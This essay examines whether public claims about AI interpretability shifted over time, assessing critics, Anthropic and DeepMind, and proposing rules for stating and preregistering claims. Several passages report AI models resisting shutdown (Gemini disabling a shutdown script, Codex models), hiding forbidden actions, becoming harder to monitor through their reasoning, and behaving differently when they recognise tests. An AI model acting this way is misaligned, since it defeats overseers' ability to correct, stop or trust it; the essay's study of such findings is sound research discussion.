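Ngo's objection to "I don't see how X" is only half right. The phrase is harmless as an expression of doubt, and it invites an explanation. But Segerie used it under a heading stating that auditing for deception with interpretability was out of reach. That is a claim he has to defend, and not seeing how to do something is weak evidence that nobody can. Ngo's example of a straw man, Segerie's remark about looking at "random bits of the model", was unfair. The words were Nanda's, and Segerie had quoted them in full and considered a more charitable reading.

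Ngo also had a burden of proof, because "our clear best bet" is a comparison. Another commenter challenged it by suggesting that researchers who want a principled understanding of deep learning should work directly on mathematical theories of it and use interpretability to find where those theories fail. Defenders of interpretability replied that such theories had so far explained little about how networks come to reflect the structure of the real world. The discussion that followed was detailed and useful, but it began only after someone asked for the comparison.

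Ngo's historical examples can't settle the matter, because he chose cases that turned out well. One commenter instead compared interpretability to medieval inventors' repeated attempts to build perpetual motion machines. Both writers assume that interpretability resembles the cases they chose, which is what they need to show.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a more careful defence in the same comments. He described his team's work mainly as a bet on creating new abilities that later safety techniques could use, and said he didn't try to trace a path from each project to a final benefit. He was keen to try interpretability on practical tasks because a practical task "keeps you honest", since researchers who don't understand the model will fail. He didn't necessarily expect interpretability to beat other methods yet. Shah claimed only that the work was worth exploring, and he named a way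 to find out if it was going wrong.

### What a critic has to prove

Anyone who says "interpretability will never work" has to defend that claim, which is much stronger than "it doesn't work yet". Failures of current tools support the weaker claim, but the stronger one needs an argument that also applies to tools nobody has invented. The commenter who brought up perpetual motion acknowledged that showing such machines were impossible took sound theory, so by his own analogy he needed an equally strong theory about neural networks. Later critics of the field, including Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, have the same burden of proof whenever they predict permanent failure.

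An argument can also be too broad for the conclusion its author wants. Shah noticed that two of Segerie's objections, that interpretability could help people build more powerful AI and that models could learn to fool the tools, apply to almost any technique for building aligned models. If the objections are good, they count against most alignment research. Segerie accepted that a version of his argument applied to alignment in general, but his title mentioned only interpretability.

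In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob interprets sweeping criticism of interpretability as the claim that it won't noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of possible futures. He thinks it is enough to refute this claim by describing one concrete future, with non-negligible probability, in which interpretability does help.

Vaintrob's example relies on how physicists study large structures without tracking every atom. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand from its beams and loads, because small variations in the metal's crystals affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities. Neural networks might be similar, with simple operations at one level and complex behaviours such as deception at another. If only a few complex behaviours were active at each token, a monitor could check all of them with little computation. Vaintrob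 doesn't predict this will happen, and he doesn't consider any of his scenarios more than 50% likely.

Vaintrob's standard is too easy to meet. A critic who says that interpretability will fail to help in 95% of possible futures can accept that it would help in a scenario with a 2% chance of happening. Such a scenario refutes only the claim that interpretability can't help at all. But Vaintrob's main conclusion, that some research of this kind is worth doing, survives this objection, because a 2% chance of a large benefit can justify a modest project.

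Segerie never said that interpretability could not work, and he thought that some people should continue with it. About a year and a half after the post, he rated how likely he now thought each of its claims was to be right. He stood by his claim that interpretability was bad at predicting what future systems would do. He now thought "out of reach" was a little too strong for auditing deception. He also admitted that he had been too confident that researchers couldn't list a model's features, because SAEs had worked better than he expected, and he rejected his earlier worry that useful results would be too dangerous to publish.

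He still thought his main claim, that people can do better without interpretability, was basically right, though he was unsure about the future. He wrote that he couldn't name one mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. Further down, he cited a report from Sieve that SAEs had done that when steering a model, though he thought it might still be a toy example.

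## Public statements about interpretability, checked for shifts

Segerie reviewed his own post and rated its claims by whether he still held them. For most public statements about interpretability, someone else has to compare the speaker's earlier and later words. The test for a fair charge of shifting is strict, and none of the cases below meets all five of its conditions. Some of the statements were nevertheless false, and others were too vague to check.

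### Andreessen Horowitz and the "resolved" black box

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden that although supporters of AI safety guidelines often call AI models black boxes, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm used the same sentence in its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry. One of its general partners, Martin Casado, repeated the claim at a US Senate forum.

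The firm claimed at least coverage on the claim scale when it wrote "resolved", and it drew a guarantee from that claim when it wrote that the advances were "ensuring the integrity" of open-source models. The guarantee wouldn't follow even if the claim were true, because someone who could read every step of a model's reasoning might discover that the model was planning something terrible.

The firm didn't say which advances it meant. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the best-known interpretability result of that autumn, was about a one-layer language model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind responded that almost any machine-learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false", according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book against building superhuman AI. The page also quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability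 researcher at OpenAI, who in 2024 called it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

The first three conditions of the test hold. The firm spoke for itself each time, its words are on record, and it used them to argue against regulation. The programmer John Carmack and the other outsiders who signed the letter to Biden are also responsible for its contents, because signing a joint statement means declaring agreement with it.

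The fourth condition fails because nobody retreated to a weaker claim. When pressed, Casado acknowledged that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. Neither said that "resolved" had only ever meant "improved". The firm repeated the sentence to several audiences, but that wasn't a return to the claim, because nobody had yet conceded that it was false.

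This was a false claim rather than a shift, and two of its backers admitted it was false. Their admissions may not have reached the people who needed to hear them. If Anyone Builds It reports no known case of the firm or any signatory asking the American or British government to correct the record.

Interpretability researchers can't be blamed for the sentence either, since they hadn't made the claim and several of them publicly denied it. Anyone who cites it as evidence that the field oversells itself is attributing someone else's claim to them.

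### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Anthropic is a harder case because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made claims of varying strength in one essay. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) describes present results, a company goal, a personal bet and a distant hope.

| Words in the essay | Status | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "we can 'trace' the model's thinking" | Result | Mechanism |
| Interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" | Company goal for 2027 | Reliable detection |
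| A true "MRI for AI" | Bet on the next 5 to 10 years | Reliable detection |
| "systematically block all jailbreaks" | Something that "might" be possible if people could look inside models | Guarantee |

He labels these clearly enough that a careful reader can tell them apart. He also raises some of the main objections himself, such as that Anthropic had found, by hand, only a small number of the millions of circuits he expects to exist.

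Two statements in the essay do seem to conflict, though. Near the beginning, where Amodei wants readers to worry, he writes that nobody can explain in any detail why a model summarising a document picks one word over another. Later, where he wants them to be hopeful, he writes that researchers can already see how a model reasons through some problems, such as planning its rhymes in a poem. The statements are compatible if the first describes the usual situation and the second a few exceptions. Quoted alone, the first understates what Anthropic had published a month earlier, and the second overstates how often the methods worked. Amodei didn't move from one claim to the other under pressure from critics, so this isn't a shift under the test.

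The 2027 goal is more of a problem because it is unclear what would count as meeting it. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of fault. One tool catches 60% of the faults of every kind. Another catches 99% of six kinds and none of the other four, which comes to 59.4% overall. Either could be said to detect "most model problems", but a clean result from the first would be weak evidence against every kind of fault, while a clean result from the second would be strong evidence against six kinds and no evidence about the other four.

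The deadline is ambiguous too. In early December 2026, "by 2027" left Anthropic either four weeks or almost thirteen months, depending on whether it meant the start or the end of 2027. People often set goals they don't expect to reach, and Amodei's longer bet runs from 2030 to 2035, so a critic who treats the 2027 goal as his forecast has misread him.

### Whether the company kept the goal

Anthropic publishes goals of this kind in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a set of safety rules that the company has revised many times since first releasing it (Anthropic, 2023). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the roadmap's goals are supposed to be "ambitious but achievable", and Anthropic says missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

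The May 2026 version of Anthropic's roadmap doesn't include the 2027 interpretability goal. Anthropic (2026) mentions interpretability there under one goal, set for October 2026, to assess systematically whether Claude behaves as the company's constitution describes. The assessments "will incorporate findings from our interpretability research", and staff will check their methods on models that they have deliberately misaligned. Anthropic promises to use interpretability but doesn't state a level of performance. Its log of policy changes up to 26 May 2026 doesn't list any interpretability goal as added, changed or dropped.

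For goals that are on its roadmap, Anthropic publishes updates that let outsiders tell whether it did what it had planned. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties it had run from April to September. When the company postponed part of a security project from May to September 2026, it announced the new date and explained that it had moved the staff to more urgent work. For the interpretability goal, which is not on the roadmap, outsiders have only Amodei's sentence.

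In an update dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason Lindsey gives is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, people who read only a model's words will miss more of what it does. Another reason is that models have misbehaved outside the laboratory, including through cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators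 wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

This is an honest revision, though a critic might call it a retreat from the bailey of full understanding to the motte of useful monitoring. The team had presented full understanding as an aim and never reported it as a result. Three years earlier, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) had introduced the team's long-term hopes as "motivating aspirations" that depended on overcoming the problems of the day. The team also announced the change and gave reasons that anyone can examine.

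The new priorities aren't obviously a retreat from the 2027 goal, either. A team that wants to detect most model problems soon should probably work on monitoring, even if that leaves most of the model unexplained. The new priorities could therefore be the quickest way to reach Amodei's target, or a sign that the target has quietly lapsed. Lindsey's points about monitoring and misbehaviour don't help decide between these, because they concern what safety work needs and would be good reasons whether the old agenda had been going well or badly. The verdict on the 2027 goal is therefore undecided. It will count as a shift only if Anthropic claims to have met the goal by pointing to something weaker, such as the fact that interpretability now contributes to every assessment.

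### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change more bluntly a year earlier, on 1 December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote that they had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. They had been "disappointed by the amount of progress" from ambitious work, including their own, and said most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as long chains of reasoning by tool-using models.

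Nanda and colleagues blamed part of the disappointment on how they had measured progress. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, which it judged mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but although an SAE with no error would have been wonderful, nobody knew what a small reduction in error meant. They say they learned far more from trying to use SAEs for something, even when other methods worked better, as in the experiments on harmful requests.

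They now want each project to have a "proxy task", a test on today's models whose result would change a researcher's mind about whether she is getting closer to a real safety goal. They suggest starting with the simplest method and spending about two weeks on any open-ended exploration before looking for such a task.

Nanda and colleagues' favourite example is the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model was steered away from recognising Anthropic's tests as tests, its measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs, which the field had spent years developing, didn't beat it. Nanda and colleagues themselves raise the main worry about the 8%, that the steering direction might contain something related to misalignment and so have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. They doubt this happened.

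Their post makes an unusually explicit change to what "interpretability" covers.

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Monitoring and steering |
| Without using them | Reading the model's written reasoning | Ordinary machine learning |

Nanda and colleagues say the team used to work only on research that was both mechanistic and interpretability, and now works on research that is either or both. Asked whether this is really mechanistic interpretability, they answer, "We would say no, it is not," and add that "semantics are unimportant here".

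That may be true for choosing projects, but the semantics matter a lot for judging the field's progress. Under the post's own classification, steering Sonnet was a use of internals and not interpretability, because its purpose was control. But the post is called a vision *for interpretability*, and it credits the success to "interpretability researchers". A reader could easily conclude that interpretability had repaired the test, and then count this as evidence that researchers understand models better. The post is using the word in the cultural sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe described, in which work belongs to the field because of who did it.

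Nanda and his colleagues don't make that inference. They list the example under the heading that partial understanding was enough. They also concede the criticism a hostile reader would most want to make. To the question "Aren't you just giving up?" they reply, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes", and explain that they never needed complete reverse-engineering to make AI safer. The following day Nanda presented the same change to a live audience, again as a pivot to a more pragmatic vision. The team said it had dropped the strong aim, and it hasn't taken it up again. This is another honest revision, clearer than Anthropic's because the team named its own disappointment as a cause.

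### The defenders of full understanding

In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo made much the same objection as in his exchange with Segerie two years earlier. He thought that asking for a theory of impact within ten years steers people away from important science, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Nanda and colleagues had already agreed in the post that some of the field should follow its curiosity, though they said they disagreed among themselves about how much. They thought researchers already did plenty of this because they enjoy it.

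Ngo's revision of his comment that "everyone sure seems to have given up" was also honest. When Rohin Shah challenged him, Ngo edited the comment to make clear that much of it was aimed at other parts of AI safety, and later said that he should have written something more precise.

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He defines the goal as "to fully understand how neural networks work" and argues that the field has made plenty of progress towards it, citing circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful than earlier ones. He thinks understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what has gone wrong in a model.

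In 2024, the same researcher considered it accurate to say that nobody understands how neural networks work. This doesn't conflict with his 2025 statement, because in 2024 he was describing what people had achieved, and in 2025 he described what they should try to achieve and said they were getting nearer. His claim of progress is about particular circuits, which puts it at the grade of mechanism. He also told commenters that he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team, so his view can't be attributed to his employer.

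*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a forum post, imagines the ambitious programme producing "actual guarantees about models", for example that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and sees no equivalent benefit from the pragmatic approach. The post is explicit that this is only imagined. Gao made a much weaker claim, defending the work because it helps people find faults. Since the two claims come from different speakers, treating Gao's circuits as the motte and the guarantees as the bailey would not show that either speaker shifted.

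The post is right that the pivot has a drawback. If only complete understanding could support a guarantee, a team that stops pursuing it also gives up on guarantees. DeepMind's researchers would presumably accept this, since Nanda already doubted that interpretability could provide very high reliability. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which presents a tool called Predictive Concept Decoders, sides with neither camp and says that each gets something important right and misses something. It credits the pragmatists with insisting on actual behaviour and data.

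### When a better score passes for understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, criticises the pragmatic approach more sharply. It distinguishes between learning something real about how a model represents, computes or generalises and improving a number that researchers care about. A method can do either without the other. The essay predicts that a field which tries to track both will end up tracking only the second, because "the metric moved" is easier to show, and that eventually nobody will ask separately what they have learned about the model.

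The main example in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. Its makers warned that it could describe "structure that is not actually present", and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description. The essay concludes that such tools fail at understanding and might also fail at safety, because a safety team could end up monitoring thoughts that the describing model had invented.

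The worry about understanding is sound, but the worry about safety depends on how often the tool hallucinates, which the essay doesn't report. A monitor could be very useful if it invented a thought in one transcript out of a thousand, but not if it did so in one out of three. "Can hallucinate" is true in both cases, so it's a reason to measure the tool but not yet a reason to reject it.

The complaint about shifting claims doesn't apply to Nanda's team, which kept the two measures separate in the Sonnet case. The team also gives an example where the two moved together without anyone looking inside a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they rewrote the prompt to say that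 shutdown came first, it complied every time. Their explanation led to a correct prediction, but it was an explanation of Gemini only. Another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

The essay's worry does apply to the team's advice on checking insights. In the post, the team recommends predicting the effect of an intervention and says a correct prediction is "evidence your understanding is real". It is evidence, but the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues gave the predicted response for two different algorithms, so one successful prediction may fit several explanations. If a team stops at the first success, a validated effect will be recorded as an understood mechanism without anyone lying or changing their mind.

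### A lens on a model's "workspace"

Anthropic's July 2026 paper on an internal workspace, or "J-space", shows how much a name can add to a method. The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic describes as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. It records how much each number at a later stage of a computation would change if each number at an earlier stage changed slightly. For a layer $\ell$, researchers compute such a table $J_{\ell,i}$ at each of a large number $N$ of token positions and take the plain average:

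$$\bar J_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{\ell,i}.$$

Applying this average to the layer's activations turns them into a list of words. One advantage over a probe is that the lens comes from the model's own computation, not from labels that somebody chose. But like any average, it can hide effects that cancel out. If a direction makes the word "Texas" more likely by two units in half of contexts and less likely by two units in the other half, its average effect is zero. The lens would show nothing, even though the direction matters in every context.

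In October 2026 Anthropic published a correction to the method by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. Some positions, they reported, contribute "very noisy gradients that corrupt the average". Their new version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes an average $\bar J_{\ell,k}$ for each cluster $k$, and combines these with learned weights:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_k w_{\ell,k}\, \bar J_{\ell,k}.$$

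In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The new version also computes the sensitivities differently, using a change from a variant called the R-lens, and filters out words that look spurious. In the researchers' own tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

This is a plain case of honest revision. The team found a fault in its own tool, described it, and released the code and a public demonstration. But the filtering calls for some caution, because removing words that make no sense will make the rest more sensible whether or not it's closer to what the model is doing. So the comparison with the older lenses is informative only to the extent that the tests had known answers.

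The wording covers claims of different strengths. Saying that the lens lists certain words at a certain layer describes a pattern. Anthropic's October statement that they are variables "used for the model's reasoning" is a claim about a mechanism, which researchers have to support by changing the variable and showing that the reasoning changes. "Workspace" suggests a still larger claim, that many of the model's processes draw on a shared store. Psychologists will also recognise the word from global workspace theory, in which Bernard Baars proposed that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to other processes.

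An admirer could take the paper as evidence that a model has a mind's eye, and a critic could attack Anthropic for claiming so, but neither reading follows from the method, which yields only a list of words. To show that Anthropic made the larger claim, a critic has to quote Anthropic, not other people who are enthusiastic about the paper. It is undecided whether the workspace is a real mechanism in the model or a convenient name for whatever the lens picks up. The lens is a poor basis for certainty either way, because its makers found within three months that its averages were corrupted.

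### From "no guarantees" to "no value"

Arguments against interpretability can also shift between claims. A sceptic could say that interpretability "doesn't work", support this by showing that it can't guarantee anything, and conclude that nobody should fund it. In the premise, "doesn't work" would mean "gives no guarantee", which is easy to defend, but in the conclusion it would mean "has no use".

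The title of *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a May 2025 essay by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and the writer Laura Hiscott, makes it an obvious one to check for shifting claims. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that years of effort had produced little real insight into how AI systems behave. They thought this was because large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, which people can't usefully reduce to a set of small, tidy mechanisms. They wanted researchers to work from the top down instead, by studying patterns spread across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

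They held one position and argued for it, so the charge of shifting from "no guarantees" to "no value" fails. They objected to the track record and the nature of the object, and didn't need the premise that only guarantees count. They still saw value in looking inside models, because the approach they preferred also reads and changes activations. In the terms of the DeepMind table, they objected to one way of working in the top row.

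The then-new experiments on SAE probes supported Hendrycks and Hiscott, as did DeepMind's change of course that December. But their claim that interpretability had produced little insight has to hold for the best results as well as the worst. Two months before their essay, Lindsey and colleagues had made Claude name the capital of California by replacing another state's features with California's. This was a modest insight into one behaviour, and it came from the kind of work that Hendrycks and Hiscott thought misguided. Their prediction about complex systems may still hold for behaviours such as deception, for which nobody has shown a comparable result.

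Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, answered several such criticisms in August 2025 in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. One was that interpretability "has not led to major innovations so far". He calls this unfair and gives examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of seeing what an image classifier responds to to find a better classifier, which had the best results at the time on a standard test. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual attention layers. Studying odd "register" tokens improved image models, and work on causal abstraction improved steering.

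These examples refute the claim that the field has never been useful, but they don't quite refute the criticism as Potts states it. The critic said "major innovations", and Potts first replies that interpretability has led to "improvements", which is a weaker word. How major those improvements were is open to argument. A critic like Hendrycks could also accept the whole list, because most of it is about making models perform better and none of it is about making them safe. Potts wasn't trying to show that interpretability had made models safe. He and the safety critics were answering different questions, so anyone who says either side won has to say which question they mean.

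### The cost of claiming too little

Samuel Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, warned about this kind of error before most of these disputes began. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), he argued that researchers who were tired of hype about language models had started to make false claims that understated the models' abilities, often by citing failures of older, weaker systems as though they showed the limits of current ones. He thought this was dangerous because it makes researchers less credible when they warn about present harms and leaves people unprepared if the technology advances quickly, as it then did.

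Bowman's warning was about the abilities of language models, but it also applies to interpretability. Much of the evidence against strong claims for interpretability comes from GPT-2, from networks small enough to search exhaustively, or from SAE designs that researchers have since changed. Someone who writes in late 2026 that "interpretability can't find hidden goals" based on a 2025 experiment may be repeating the same mistake. A company that believed the claim might skip an easy probe that would have caught something.

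If Anyone Builds It supports interpretability, and its writers say they once urged a foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. But they guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. They compare it with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant and what changing it would do, and the writers say interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding.

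They immediately add that the thousandth is "not a calculated figure", which is more candid than most people are about numbers in this debate. But no method could produce such a figure, and a reader may remember the number and forget the caveat. The comparison also uses a standard of coverage that hardly anything grown or evolved could meet. Doctors, for example, can reliably diagnose diabetes without knowing what every molecule in a patient does.

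The page handles one particular case better. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce investigated why a small Llama model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book and is a well-known pessimist about AI, says he started applauding. He then points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. His account is fair to the result, which is a well-supported effect with a plausible mechanism, and does not overstate it.

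### What motives can and can't show

Almost everyone quoted here had something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and was opposing rules for them. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage" and is investing in interpretability start-ups. He also wants export controls on chips for China, partly because a lead of a year or two could give interpretability time to mature. Hendrycks had helped develop the top-down approach that his essay recommended. The website that gives the one-thousandth figure was made to persuade people that AI is out of control.

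Motive is a poor guide to who has overclaimed, because the same company can benefit both from appearing to understand its models, which makes it look safe, and from appearing not to, which may help it escape blame for what they do. *When the Black Box Problem Becomes the Default Message* recounts an argument that AI companies benefit from blurring the line between what can't be known about their models and what they could find out by spending the money. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* accuses Amodei of invoking the black box for "myth-making", and argues that being unable to edit a model's connections precisely "doesn't mean we don't know how the systems work".

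That last sentence seems to contradict Gao's statement that we don't understand how neural networks work. Chalmers's test suggests that much of the disagreement is verbal. If both sides had to avoid "know", "understand" and "work", they could probably agree that engineers can describe how a model is built and trained and can write down every calculation it performs, but usually can't say why it gave one answer and not another. They would still disagree about whether companies, to avoid responsibility, exaggerate how little engineers can explain. A list of the companies' interests won't settle that dispute; someone would have to show that a company had called something unknowable when it had the means to find out.

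A speaker's interests are more useful for deciding how much weight to give a concession. Nanda and colleagues consider whether they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google and deny it, saying that they have a lot of autonomy and that people outside AI companies had argued for the same approach. An outsider can't verify how much autonomy they have. But they didn't help their reputation by admitting that their team made "significant tactical errors" in a year of work on SAEs, nor did Carmack help his by remarking that he hadn't proofread what he signed. People rarely invent such admissions, so a reader can believe them more readily than a statement that suits the speaker.

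## Rules for stating and checking interpretability claims

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has met its 2027 goal, because nobody wrote down what would count as meeting it. In 2026 several researchers proposed rules to prevent this kind of problem. The rules cover how authors word a claim, what they decide before an experiment, and how other people check the result.

### Matching words to evidence

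Lin and Liu borrow a practice from econometrics, where papers that claim a causal effect state early on why the evidence supports a causal reading. They want conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. Authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or a claim about association. Wording that could mean either isn't acceptable.
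2. If the claim is causal, they name the identification strategy there, meaning the method that is supposed to single out one answer.
3. They list their assumptions in a numbered section, with what each one asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence supports it.
4. For each core assumption, they provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
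5. They discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu apply the norm to a 2023 paper in which Wang and colleagues described a GPT-2 circuit for the task with Mary and John. Under it, the abstract would say that activation patching supports a causal claim, provided that the circuit includes every route to the answer and that patching doesn't activate dormant ones. Wang and colleagues would then test both assumptions. Makelov and colleagues raised the problem of dormant routes a year later, but reviewers could have asked about it in 2023 if the paper had listed its assumptions.

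The fourth requirement is weaker than Lin and Liu's summary of it. On their first page they say that authors must test or stress at least one core assumption, but the detailed version lets authors state what would refute each assumption without running any tests. The first-page version is better because stating what would refute an assumption does little good until somebody looks for it.

An unstated assumption also makes later corrections harder to use. Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The result cast doubt on the assumption that an SAE recovers the model's own set of features. Earlier papers had relied on that assumption without stating it, so readers had to work out which conclusions the result affected.

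Joshi and colleagues offer a one-page checklist with seven entries. The author writes down:

1. what she is measuring, such as a probe's accuracy in identifying plural nouns at layer 8;
2. which rung of Pearl's ladder her method reaches;
3. which rung her claim requires;
4. whether the method's rung is at least as high as the claim's;
5. which alternative explanations she hasn't ruled out, for example that the probe responds to the length of a token;
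6. what she varied to test robustness, such as prompt templates or random seeds;
7. where the result applies and where it stops, for example GPT-2 small and English subject-verb agreement.

If the answer to the fourth entry is no, the author has to add experiments or weaken the claim. This makes the checklist easier to act on than Lin and Liu's norm. Its weak point is the third entry, because Joshi and colleagues grade "encodes" differently in the checklist and in their audit. An author can avoid this problem by describing what she did to the model and what happened, instead of looking for the right verb.

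*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) separates reporting rigor, which concerns how researchers present their findings, from interpretative rigor, which concerns what they infer from them. A probing paper could report its findings clearly and still draw an unsound inference from them.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets three more general standards for an explanation: people should be able to refute it, reproduce it and use it to predict something. It finds that none of four common families of methods meets all three. Probing does best on reproducibility, while attention visualizations fail all three standards. These ratings are a fair warning about methods, but a careful probing study could meet a standard that the typical one misses, so each claim still needs its own assessment.

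### Fixing the test in advance

A researcher who chooses the threshold for success after seeing the result can nearly always meet it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, therefore set four numerical thresholds before analysing a 104,448-parameter transformer that tracks brackets.

| What the explanation has to match | Bar |
| --- | --- |
| The model's output probabilities | Average divergence below 0.0001 |
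| The model's weights, after lining up equivalent versions | Largest mean squared error below 0.001 |
| The effect of patching each component | Correlation above 0.99 |
| The damage from ablating each component | Correlation above 0.99 |

The divergence in the first row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the explanation gives to output $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives it. It is zero when the two agree exactly. McCann argues that a claim which misses such a bar "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

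The explanation missed the first bar, with a divergence 1.74 times the limit. It cleared the other three, but McCann explains that these passes were uninformative. The explanation was a rewritten version of the trained model, so the weights had to match. The predicted effects came from integrated gradients, a technique whose predictions must equal the measured effects apart from a small numerical error. McCann had switched to it because the original technique's predictions correlated with the measurements at only −0.63 to 0.59 across five training runs. McCann also ran a real test by using the explanation to predict effects in separately trained copies of the model, where the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69.

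McCann kept the pass mark at 0.99 but changed what was compared with it. Researchers therefore have to set the whole procedure in advance, including how they calculate the prediction. McCann disclosed the change, so readers can discount the uninformative passes.

Other researchers have found ways to make results harder to reinterpret afterwards. Before the main circuit experiment, Mahale drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes. Mahale also logged every departure from the plan, with its date and whether the decision came before or after the affected result. The paper has a section on what it doesn't claim, where Mahale lists mistaken readings and admits to having once held two of them.

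In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) predicted that a model's activation space would twist more along the directions of active SAE features than along a mixture of active and inactive ones. Richards fixed four possible verdicts: corroborated if the whole confidence interval lay above a threshold, falsified if it lay below, inconclusive if it straddled the threshold, and undefined if there was no fair comparison. The space twisted less along the active features, so the prediction was falsified. Richards claims only a reversal at one place in Gemma 2 2B and doesn't claim that meaning reduces twisting. The verdict on a second prediction, about the order of three kinds of direction, was undefined.

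Preregistration is useful only to the extent that outsiders can check it. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) specified a sentence that the paper would have to leave out if one pattern did not appear. The researchers recorded the second at which they froze the plan and published its digital fingerprint, but the repository isn't public, so for now readers have to trust them. Richards released the full version history.

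Researchers can also mix planned and unplanned work as long as they label it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as preregistered, added later with a decision rule set before the result, exploratory, or a pilot. One preregistered gain of 6.4 points fell short of its 8.25-point threshold, and the table lists it as "unclear". *LawKAN* (2026), a machine-learning paper outside interpretability, lists 130 predictions, of which 83 met their thresholds. The list includes the misses, even those where the result was in the predicted direction.

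Evidence from other fields suggests that these habits change what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease drugs and supplements, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 later trials. By then, researchers had begun to register their main measure publicly in advance. Other things also changed around 2000, including the standard care that new treatments had to beat. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary papers with Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Part of that gap may arise because researchers choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports.

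### Checking claims after publication

Peer review happens once, but evidence about a claim keeps arriving afterward. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper showed that both were partly right and that their methods prevented direct comparison.

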